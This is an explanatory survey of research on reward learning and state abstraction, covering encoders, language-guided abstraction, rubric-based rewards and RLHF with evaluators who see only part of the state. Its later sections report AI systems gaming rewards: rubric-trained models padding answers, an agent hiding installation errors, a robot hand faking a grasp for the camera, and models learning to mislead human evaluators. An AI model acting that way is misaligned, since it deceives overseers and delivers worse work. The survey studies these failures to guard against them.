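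The choice of practice tasks also matters, and most methods draw the task vector z at random. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows why this wastes training. If policies differ in only three directions of the feature space, with a variance of 1 in each, their returns on a random task have an average variance of 3/d, where d is the number of features. With 50 features that is 0.06, so good and bad policies get almost the same return. The paper's method instead adds up the discounted features over a stretch of recorded behaviour, scales the result to length 1, and uses it as a practice task. This raised performance by 20% on average, but it also makes the agent's practice depend on what the recorded agents did. If none of them steered around a laptop, the agent may get little practice at it.

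The agent can also pick a poor policy when it has a better one available. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) start from the usual z and search nearby for one with a higher estimated return, which improves results on several benchmarks without retraining. In its basic form, the estimate uses only the average reward and the averages of the reward multiplied by each B feature, so it can't guide the search if all of these are zero. They also describe an earlier method by Sikchi and colleagues that can respond to what the encoder left out by learning separately about the part of the reward the features miss. But the agent has to interact with the environment again, so the method is no longer zero-shot.

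Some methods drop the weighted sum. Di Ventura and colleagues describe one, functional reward encoding, in which a network compresses a sample of states and their rewards into z. Its training rewards are goals, weighted sums and the outputs of random neural networks. The method is not limited to rewards in the span of φ, but how well it handles a new reward depends on the training rewards its designers chose.

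Planning doesn't remove the limit either. A world model predicts the results of actions, and some predict the next image's embedding instead of the image itself. A planner can then choose the actions whose final predicted embedding is closest to that of a goal picture. If the encoder gives two states the same embedding, they are equally close to the goal, and training the model only to predict its own embeddings doesn't force the encoder to separate them.

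### Training the encoder on preferences first

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, reverse the order and use people's preferences to train the encoder. They object that the usual training objectives leave out the person the robot is supposed to serve. One of their comparison methods learned from 500 demonstrations and rewarded a robot for bringing the scene closer to a picture of the finished task. It gave high rewards to a robot that pushed an object to the goal through an area the user had declared off limits.

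In their method, called RAPL, a person ranks three videos. The encoder learns to place the second-best video closer to the best one than the worst video is. If d₂ and d₃ are the distances of the second-best and the worst video from the best, training maximises

e^(−d₂) / (e^(−d₂) + e^(−d₃)).

With distances of 1 and 3, this is about 0.88. With equal distances it is 0.5, so training separates videos that the person ranks differently. The distance between two videos is the smallest total mismatch over all ways of matching their frames, where frames with similar embeddings have a small mismatch. The robot's reward is higher when its own behaviour is closer, by this distance, to a video of a good demonstration.

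The first tests used a simulated person. In one, a simulated arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 ranked triplets, RAPL led to success about 70% of the time, as often as the true reward did. The other learned rewards led to success little more than 10% of the time at best. Several of these methods used the same matching procedure as RAPL but with encoders that had never learned from preferences, so the encoder explains the difference between their results and RAPL's. The rank correlation between their rewards and the true one was between −0.1 and 0.19, compared with 0.59 for RAPL. Learning a reward directly from the same 150 triplets gave a correlation of 0.38, but without the ten demonstrations that RAPL used for matching. With only 25 triplets, RAPL succeeded about 45% of the time.

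Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, then tried the method on a real arm with rankings from a person. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, to place a fork in a bowl without touching the tines, and to hold a bag of chips by its edges. Collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day, so the researchers collected 20, trained the reward on them, and had it produce 200 artificial rankings for training the policy. The user then judged the robot's behaviour in 15 arrangements of each task. The table gives the share that the user approved:

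| Task | Before training | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 60 rankings | Policy trained on 100 human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bag | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials, so RAPL's small leads over the reward learned from 100 human rankings are weak evidence that it is better. But its advantage over a reward learned directly from the same 20 rankings is large in all three tasks.

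Preferences still have limited influence over this encoder. In the simulated tests, RAPL started from a network trained to classify photographs and adjusted only its last layer, so rankings could bring out only the distinctions that the earlier layers had kept. The encoder is also tailored to the preferences it learned from. In a harder version of the pushing task, the simulated person cared about the objects' shape and not their colour, so a good encoder would ignore colour. If the person later came to care about colour, the encoder might need new rankings before any reward could depend on colour.

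### One encoder for many groups of users

Training a separate encoder for every user takes feedback that most users won't give. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, share one encoder among all users and train it before looking at any preferences. Their system, PREC, pools everyone's recordings and trains the encoder to predict the next change in state from the current state and action. It then freezes the encoder, sorts users into a few groups, and fits a scoring function for each group to its members' "good" and "bad" labels. To do this, it alternates between assigning each user to the group whose function best explains their labels and refitting the functions.

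Kim and colleagues use separate scoring functions so that groups can weigh things differently and no single reward neglects minorities, but every group has to use the same learned representation. If a laptop lies still on a desk and doesn't affect how the arm moves, the encoder can predict every change without representing it. A group that wants the robot to avoid laptops might then be unable to express this with any scoring function, however many labels its members give.

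Sharing an encoder helped in the experiments. The researchers simulated 30 users who each judged 50 or 100 short clips of four walking or running robots. Users differed in how they weighed three qualities, such as stable posture, energy efficiency and a regular gait. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher with the pretrained encoder than with an ordinary network in its place. The gain was largest for the one-legged hopper (0.77 against 0.64) and smallest for the cheetah (0.80 against 0.78). PREC also did better for the least satisfied 30% of users than methods that learned one reward for everybody.

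All the simulated preferences were about how the robot moves, which is also what the encoder learned to predict. The experiments therefore favour this training objective and don't test preferences about things that stay still.

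## What happens when a language model or a rubric author decides what counts?

A language model, unlike an encoder trained in advance, can choose the features after someone describes the task. Its training text also contains plenty of relevant information, such as the fact that spilled coffee can damage a laptop. In robotics, language models pick out which objects in a scene matter. In chatbot training, language models or human experts write the rubrics.

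### Describe, select, mask

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* turns a camera image into an abstract state in three steps:

1. Describe the scene in text. Image-recognition software lists the objects it finds, with their names and locations.
2. Select the relevant features. A language model receives this list together with the user's instruction and picks out what matters for the task.
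3. Mask the rest. An image editor produces a picture in which the relevant objects are ones and everything else is zero.

If the instruction is to bring a fruit, and an orange lies on a table among brushes and drills, only the orange remains in the abstract state. Any two scenes with the orange in the same place then have the same abstract state, whatever else is on the table.

The method, Language-Guided Abstraction, trains a policy by imitation, without a reward. A network receives the masked picture and learns to output the action a demonstrator took. The policy still has the same limit as a reward, because it has to act identically in two states with the same mask.

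The researchers tested the method in a simulator with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. For each task, they asked GPT-4 a yes-or-no question about each of these 110 possibilities, such as whether the target object could be a bowl. They also asked 18 people to list the relevant features, once from scratch and once by correcting GPT-4's answers. The 13 tasks ranged from fetching a heart to sweeping up a block without touching a pan.

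Policies trained on GPT-4's selections did about as well as those trained on the human lists. Both did better than ordinary imitation learning at every number of demonstrations from 10 to 50. Using the language model also saved people significant time (p < 0.001), partly because the manual task was so tedious. A person who wanted any heart had to list all 81 colours and textures.

GPT-4 left out some options oddly. When asked for a consonant with a warm colour on it, it kept dark red and green stripes but dropped red and green stripes. The researchers' answer key for this task also leaves out a consonant, the letter T, which GPT-4 had included.

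In the simulator, the software supplied the correct name of every object. On Spot, a four-legged robot, a captioning program had to name the objects, and it caused most of the failures. It sometimes detected an object but couldn't describe it well. The language model can only select from what the captioning program lists, so that program also helps determine the abstraction.

### The laptop that nobody mentioned

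Suppose a user tells a robot to "throw away the can" and wants it to go around a laptop that is in the way, but doesn't say so. The language model keeps the can and the bin in the state abstraction and leaves out the laptop, because nothing in the instruction makes the laptop relevant. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses this failure to motivate an extended method.

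Their idea is that the user's demonstrations may reveal what the instruction left out. In one demonstration the user steers the robot straight across a shirt on the floor, and in another the user steers it around a drill. Both scenes have the same abstract state, because neither object has anything to do with throwing away a can. An imitation learner that minimises squared error would fit the average of the two paths, so if the detour passes one metre to the side of the drill, the robot learns to pass half a metre to the side of every object.

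The extended method searches for such pairs, in which the abstract states are equal but the demonstrations differ by more than a set distance. It then describes both scenes to GPT-4 and asks which hidden preferences could explain the difference, with a confidence for each, summing to 1. The method uses entropy to measure how spread out these confidences are. If the entropy is below 1, it adopts the most likely answer, and if the entropy is above 1, it asks the person. For example, confidences of 80%, 10% and 10% fall below the threshold, while four equally likely answers exceed it.

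GPT-4 then selects the features again with the preference added to the instruction. Adding "avoid electronics" brings the drill into the abstract state, along with laptops, which appeared in none of the demonstrations. After training with the drill and the shirt, the Spot robot avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers.

Peng and colleagues first tried nine simulated scenarios with preferences most people share, such as picking a ripe tomato, putting things down on a stable surface, or sweeping food around a hot stove. Each scenario had 20 demonstrations, and the relevant feature was present in half of them. The new method tended to do better than Language-Guided Abstraction and ordinary imitation, but the improvement was significant in only four of the nine scenarios. The researchers tested the policies on just five scenes per task, so small differences are hard to detect.

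The researchers then ran a study with 12 people and preferences that were more personal, such as a favourite food or a particular kind of object to avoid. GPT-4's confidence was more spread out for these, as it should be. Participants either stated their preference in a sentence or corrected a list of features. Stating it took less effort and was less frustrating (p < 0.001 for both), which the researchers call unsurprising. Policies trained after asking the person also succeeded more often than policies trained on GPT-4's best guess. But success was judged against lists that the same participants had typed, so a concern that somebody forgot to list couldn't count against any method.

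The method can detect a missing feature only if the demonstrations happen to expose it. If the floor was clear in every demonstration, the demonstrations don't differ, and the laptop stays masked. GPT-4 also receives only a list of which objects were present, not how the path changed, so the method can't learn how far from a laptop the user wants the robot to stay. GPT-4's guesses draw on internet text, which the researchers note is not a representative sample of what people around the world prefer.

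### A rubric is a list of features

When a chatbot is in training, the state is a prompt together with a response, and a rubric can serve as the state abstraction. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own list of criteria. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

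where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The list of ones and zeros is φ. With seven criteria there are at most 2⁷ = 128 different descriptions for all the responses that a model could possibly write.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. The rubric has these seven criteria, and the weights come from the labels:

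| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
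| Covers the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 5.3, so a response that meets everything except the optional criterion gets 5.0/5.3, or about 0.94. Two responses that meet all seven criteria both get a reward of 1, even if one adds that there is no need to monitor the patient's potassium. That advice is dangerous because bicarbonate lowers potassium, but no choice of weights would separate the two responses.

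Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This merges responses less strictly, since the judge reads the full text and may mark down the advice about potassium even though no criterion mentions it. This version gave the best results overall, but nobody can tell from the mark what the judge counted. Gunjal and colleagues find fixed weights more interpretable but harder to tune.

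### Who writes the criteria

Language models (GPT-4o or o3-mini) wrote most of the rubrics in that study, producing the criteria and their labels from the prompt and a reference answer. To see how much a rubric's author matters, the researchers trained the same small model on several kinds of reward and scored it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria.

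| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped, and a language model given a good answer wrote criteria about as useful as those written by humans. In a separate comparison, one generic rubric for all prompts worked less well than rubrics written for each prompt. But the test, HealthBench, is also a set of rubrics, so if the training and test criteria leave out the same quality, the scores won't reveal the omission.

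Model-written rubrics did worse in other studies. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a test on 1,147 deliberately hard pairs of responses, in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics concentrated on format and length and neglected safety and whether the task was feasible. In another test described in the survey, naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%.

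Small changes in wording can also matter. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which natural-looking edits to a rubric lowered a judge's accuracy in a chosen area by up to 27.9% without changing its scores on standard benchmarks, so checking only the benchmarks would have missed the drop.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes how human experts at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, write rubrics. The expert first reads several responses to the prompt and restates what the user wants and why. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. An expert who took the request at face value would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary.

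The author then checks each criterion against the judge by grading a response by hand and editing it so that the correct verdict flips. If the judge's verdict doesn't flip too, the author rewrites the criterion. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart", so the author had to specify that only repeated stressed consonants count. A second expert reviews the finished rubric, which has 10 to 40 criteria per prompt.

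Training on 1,000 prompts of this kind raised the share of criteria a small model met on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points. Its scores also rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two unseen benchmarks. Both benchmarks also grade with rubrics, so the gains are good evidence that models learn what rubrics contain, but weaker evidence about what rubrics omit.

Expert authors also spend much of their effort on things that users never mention, like the laptop. In the expert-written rubrics for research reports that Chen and colleagues describe, 39.4% of the criteria covered qualities that users expect but don't ask for. The best systems met fewer than 68% of these criteria.

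### When the judge is wrong

A rubric can fail because the judge applies a criterion badly or because the rubric has no criterion for the fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions using an existing set of automatically generated rubrics. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three much more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but played no part in training. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% in each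 subject.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the judge had newly credited were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

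HealthBench scores confirmed the difference. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and kept almost all of the gain.

Judges most often erred by giving credit when a response met only one of a criterion's two requirements. They also accepted claims that the response only implied, or gave credit for being on the right topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

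In all these cases φ contains the right feature but computes it badly, and a better judge reduces the problem. The panel's agreement with human medical and science experts was about 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect, which is roughly how well human graders agree with one another.

### When no criterion covers the fault

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the responses of the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those of the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel members judged the pairs both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

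Without the rubric, the panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are the likely explanation. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded it for avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. After weighting, the first change added 13.4 points to the reward and the second subtracted only 0.2. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model also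 met 60.4% of the criteria that require safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, yet the panel rated its responses as slightly less safe.

Merged states only partly explain the drop in factual correctness. Some of the rubrics had a criterion against medically incorrect statements, but criteria that check for correctness carried just 3.6% of the total weight. A larger weight could help in rubrics that have such a criterion, but the others give a response the same reward with or without a false sentence, unless the sentence affects another criterion.

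The comparison is less neutral than the phrase "without the rubric" suggests. The panel members still followed written instructions, which listed conciseness as a quality and required them to count false claims. Under these instructions, a response with many items, several of them wrong, should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. They therefore used a different description of the responses, one that suits the original model's shorter answers.

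Counting false claims also penalises length. A response with five or more false claims got the lowest mark for correctness, however long it was. When the trained model met more of the criteria for including information, it tended to make more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of its claims that were false did not tend to rise (−0.01). A reader who wants a thorough answer might penalise the extra errors less than the panel did. No physician compared the two models' responses, and the researchers trained each model only once.

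Even so, all three judges agreed on the direction, and a fall of 2.9 points in conciseness on a seven-point scale is hard to dismiss. A stronger judge also prevented much of the decline. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, but by 0.95 and 0.31 with the stronger one. The remaining decline is consistent with gaps and poor weights in the rubrics. Confirming this would require changing the rubrics and training again, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to later work.

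### Must every fixed rubric fail?

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a theorem that seems to rule out fixed rubrics altogether. For any finite list of criteria c₁, …, cₙ, there is some true reward R for which

the smallest possible value of E[(R − α₁c₁ − … − αₙcₙ − β)²] = Var(R).

The left side is the average squared error of the best weighted sum of the criteria. The right side, the variance of R, is the error from always predicting the average reward. The rubric therefore has no predictive value for this R.

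A rubric might have two criteria, "the prompt is in French" and "the response is in French", with all four combinations equally common. The user wants the languages to match, so the reward is +1 if both are French or neither is, and −1 otherwise. Half of the French responses match their prompts, as do half of the others, so the average reward is 0 whether or not the response is in French. The same is true of the prompt. As a result, no weighted sum of the two criteria predicts the reward better than a constant guess of 0, even though a scoring function that checked whether both criteria are met or both unmet would always be right. The failure here comes from using a weighted sum, as it did for the zero-shot agents whose features kept every desk distinct.

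If a rubric describes two responses identically, no scoring function based on it can represent a reward that differs between them. The same limitation applies to any description that treats different things as the same, including many that work well in practice.

The theorem also holds only if n criteria are applied to at least n + 2 kinds of response, a condition that real text easily meets. If there are only two kinds of response and one criterion distinguishes them, a weighted sum can match any reward.

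The theorem is not a reason to prefer criteria that a language model writes afresh for each prompt, although Gupta and colleagues use it to argue for them. Suppose the model writes at most 20 criteria per prompt, and always the same ones for the same prompt. The scores on the first criterion, the second and so on are then a fixed list of 20 functions of the prompt and response. The theorem applies to this list, so there is a reward that the generated criteria fail to predict.

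Gupta and colleagues say they offer the theorem as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of such methods in real settings. Chen and colleagues go further in their survey, writing that fixed rubrics are mathematically guaranteed to fail across tasks and that the probability of a fixed rubric staying aligned approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. But the theorem contains no probabilities and proves only that one bad reward exists for each rubric. That reward may not resemble anything a person wants. Experiments support prompt-specific criteria better than the theorem does. Generic rubrics did worse in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, and Gupta and colleagues' generated criteria improved on earlier results by 2.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of how well judges pick the better response.

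### Adding criteria and penalties

One way to repair omissions is to keep writing criteria while the model trains. Chen and colleagues describe systems that compare responses from the current model with those from a reference model and turn the differences into new criteria. Another system adds a negative rule whenever it detects a new way of gaming the reward. These methods resemble the robot's search for demonstrations that its abstract states can't explain. They can add criteria only for differences that appear in the responses and that the language model identifies as important.

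Penalties are meant to discourage unnecessary or false content. Mehta and colleagues divide their criteria into required ones, ones that can only add to the reward, and ones that can only reduce it. Their 15.5-point gain comes from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the penalties contributed.

Gunjal and colleagues tested penalties separately and found no effect. Their model scored 37.2% on HealthBench both with and without the pitfall criteria. They suggest that the pitfall criteria a language model writes are too vague or irrelevant because it has difficulty predicting another model's mistakes. The test may also have missed an effect. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate that HealthBench gives 76% of its weight to criteria that reward including something, so a model that learned to leave out bad content would gain little on it.

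Listing what a response should avoid is harder than listing what it should contain, because an answer can go wrong in endless ways. A broad criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers every factual error, including the advice about potassium. But it is much harder to apply than "recommends about 150 milliequivalents", since the judge has to know which statements are false. Mehta and colleagues tell their rubric authors to break up criteria that are too broad to grade reliably, and to include the correct answers in factual criteria. This reduces judge errors, but the rubric then depends more on its author anticipating each mistake.

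When a task has many good answers, a rubric author may do better to start from the mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Ikezogwo and colleagues in which the judge lists what is wrong with a response instead of checking it against required content. The idea is that errors are often more limited and easier to list than good answers. The judge's own concepts then determine what counts as an error.

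## What if the human evaluator cannot tell the states apart?

Feature lists, encoders and rubrics merge states inside the learning system. States can also merge earlier, if the person giving feedback cannot tell them apart. For example, an owner who watches the coffee robot on a screen that cuts off the laptop cannot distinguish states that differ only in the laptop.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes a program that learned to control a simulated robot hand from a person's comparisons of short video clips. The program was supposed to grasp a ball, but it fooled the evaluators by putting the hand between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

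A flat picture doesn't show depth. A ball 2 metres from the camera and 20 centimetres to the right appears at the same point on the screen as a hand 1 metre away and 10 centimetres to the right. A simulator has exact positions for both, so the state description could easily have included the gap between them. But a hand grasping the ball and a hand hovering in front of it looked alike in the clips, so the evaluators had no reason to judge them differently.

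The team fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help evaluators judge depth. This changed what the evaluators saw but not the learning method. However, someone had to notice the trick first, and evaluators see only a small part of what a system does. In the same project, for example, a person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours.

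### What the standard method ends up rewarding

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on comparisons, treats evaluators as if they had seen everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when they haven't. In their model, the agent has access to the full sequence of states s, while the evaluator sees only a view of it, O(s). From this view, the evaluator forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might have produced it. The evaluator then judges the view by its average return under that belief:

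G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where G is the true return. With enough comparisons, RLHF learns G_obs and takes it for G, so training maximises how good the behaviour looks. Two sequences with the same view always have the same G_obs. The view O therefore acts as a state abstraction, even if the reward model receives the full state.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hides errors. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it failed and hid the error.

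Suppose, for example, that a working installation is worth 6, skipping is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. An attempt succeeds half the time. The evaluator thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure, so it rates the log 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

| What the agent does | True average value | How it looks on average |
|---|---|---|
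| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.2 |
| Installs, shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs, hides errors | 0 | 2.4 |

RLHF teaches this agent to hide errors. Showing errors would look better to the evaluator only if they thought that an empty log hides a failure more than two-thirds of the time. In simulations of the paper's own version, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where this kind of calculation predicts.

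Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the agent makes the evaluator overestimate it more than the best policy would and looks better than that policy as a result. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A suspicious evaluator causes a different failure, *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. If attempts succeed only 10% of the time, the best choice is to skip the installation. But an evaluator who thinks 90% of empty logs hide a failure rates skipping at −5.4. A normal attempt is worth −3 on average, and the evaluator rates it at −3, so the agent makes the attempt. In another of the paper's examples, the agent fills the log with details the evaluator would rather not read, just to show that it did the work.

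Suppose each state always produces the same view, the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look the best. The paper proves that the policy RLHF prefers must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Both problems would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned about it perfectly. For example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always hides errors would rate every empty log at −6. But training keeps changing the policy, so the evaluator would have to keep updating that knowledge.

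*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* gives evidence from real evaluators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's output before and after training:

| Task | Evaluators' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
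| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training raised people's approval but not necessarily the share of correct outputs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong about the answers more often than they were right. When the researchers trained on the reward they actually wanted, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than training in general. These evaluators could see the outputs themselves, not just a log, but two answers can still look equally good to someone who can't find the error in one of them.

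### What remains unknown when the beliefs are known

The problem arises partly because RLHF uses the wrong model of the evaluator. If the learner knew the evaluator's beliefs B, it could look for returns G that would lead a person with those beliefs to make the observed choices. Lang and colleagues show that this recovers some of the missing information, but sometimes not all of it.

The log of a successful installation is the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator rates this log at 6 and thinks suppression was on in half of such cases. The rating fits a value of 6 for success both with and without suppression, but it also fits 20 with suppression and −8 without, since these average to 6. A learner that learned the second pair would have a strong incentive to hide errors, even though its model of the evaluator was correct.

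In general, a change in returns does not affect the evaluator's comparisons if it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every view. These changes form a kernel, like the one behind the teaching risk. But not every such change is possible, because returns are sums of rewards for single states. Changing the reward of one state changes the return of every sequence that contains it, and some of those changes would affect the evaluator's choices. In the example with the overlong log, this restriction removes the ambiguity completely, so known beliefs and enough comparisons determine the returns up to a constant.

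The researchers tested the idea in four small settings with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while the version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. So only two of the successes support the theory, and both come from the example where the ambiguity vanishes.

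They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. This is useful because nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs exactly, and beliefs differ between people and can change quickly. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied beliefs about what an agent can do. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An evaluator who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, but a car trained on that preference may drive less well and go off the cliff.

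People's preferences changed significantly when Dandekar and colleagues primed them to hold different beliefs about an agent's abilities. These beliefs concern what the agent will do later, not hidden parts of the state, so the study doesn't test Lang and colleagues' method. But it shows that evaluators who watch the same clip can judge it differently because of their beliefs about the agent, so a learner would also have to model those beliefs.

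### Ratings as sums of believed features

A belief over every possible sequence of states is far too detailed for any real task, and people don't think that way. Lang and colleagues suggested instead modelling people's expectations about the features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this into a theory with three parts.

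The first part is the person's ontology, which they write as λ. For each outcome τ (everything that actually happened), λ(τ) lists how strongly each of the person's features is present. The person's value for the outcome is a weighted sum of this list:

value of τ = w · λ(τ).

The evaluator doesn't have access to τ, only to an observation o. So the theory also has a list of beliefs, ε(o), which gives how strongly the evaluator thinks each feature is present after seeing o. The rating uses the same weights as the value, but applies them to the beliefs:

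rating of o = w · ε(o).

An evaluator with sound values can therefore give a mistaken rating because of a false belief. If the learner knows λ and ε, it can infer w from the ratings and apply it to what really happened.

One of their examples is an evaluator who misses a vulnerability in a piece of code. Suppose this evaluator has two features, "works" and "secure", and assumes that any program that runs properly is also secure. For every such program, ε(o) = (1, 1), and the evaluator gives a rating of 1. The learner can conclude that

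w(works) + w(secure) = 1,

and nothing more. A program that works but has a security hole has λ(τ) = (1, 0), so its value is w(works) alone. This could be 0.9 if the person hardly cares about security, 0.2 if they care a lot, or −5 if an insecure program is worse than none. A million more ratings of 1 wouldn't narrow it down.

Suppose one program contains a strange comment that makes the evaluator doubt its security, so that ε(o) = (1, 0.5) and the rating is 0.6. Halving the belief in security lowered the rating by 0.4, so w(secure) = 0.8 and w(works) = 0.2, and the insecure program is worth 0.2. The learner needs the evaluator's beliefs to vary but not to be true, so it can infer these values even though the evaluator has still never recognised an insecure program and the one with the strange comment may have been safe.

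Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if every change to the weights that leaves all ratings the same also leaves the values of all outcomes the same. In a finite case like this one, that means each outcome's feature list is a weighted sum of the evaluator's belief lists. The insecure program satisfies this because

(1, 0) = 2 × (1, 0.5) − (1, 1),

which gives it a value of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. With a complete model, the ratings determine the value of every outcome, including those the evaluator always misjudges.

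Completeness assumes exact ratings and exactly known beliefs. If the evaluator gave the doubtful program 0.65 instead of 0.6, the learner would value the insecure one at 0.3 instead of 0.2. The error is larger when the evaluator has only slight doubts. With a belief in security of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the calculation becomes 10 × 0.92 − 9 × 1 = 0.2, and an error of 0.05 in the 0.92 rating changes the result by 0.5. A mistake about the evaluator's beliefs also causes an error. If the evaluator believes the program is 60% likely to be secure, the rating is 0.68, and a learner that assumes 50% will value the insecure program at 0.36.

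### Covering the person's features with others

Nobody can write down a person's features, but Lang and Forré show that a learner can use a different belief model, with its own features, if that model *covers* the person's. It covers the person's model if, for any weights the person might have, some weights in the new model produce the same values for all outcomes and the same ratings for all observations. If the new model is also complete, the learner can fit the model's weights to the ratings and compute the right values from them.

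A linear translation between the two ontologies is enough to guarantee covering. Write the new model's lists as λ̂(τ) and ε̂(o), and suppose that a single matrix A turns both into the person's lists:

λ(τ) = A λ̂(τ) and ε(o) = A ε̂(o).

The person's value w · λ(τ) then equals (Aᵀw) · λ̂(τ), and the rating w · ε(o) equals (Aᵀw) · ε̂(o), so the same new weights, Aᵀw, reproduce both. A has to exist, but the learner never has to find it or know what the person's features are.

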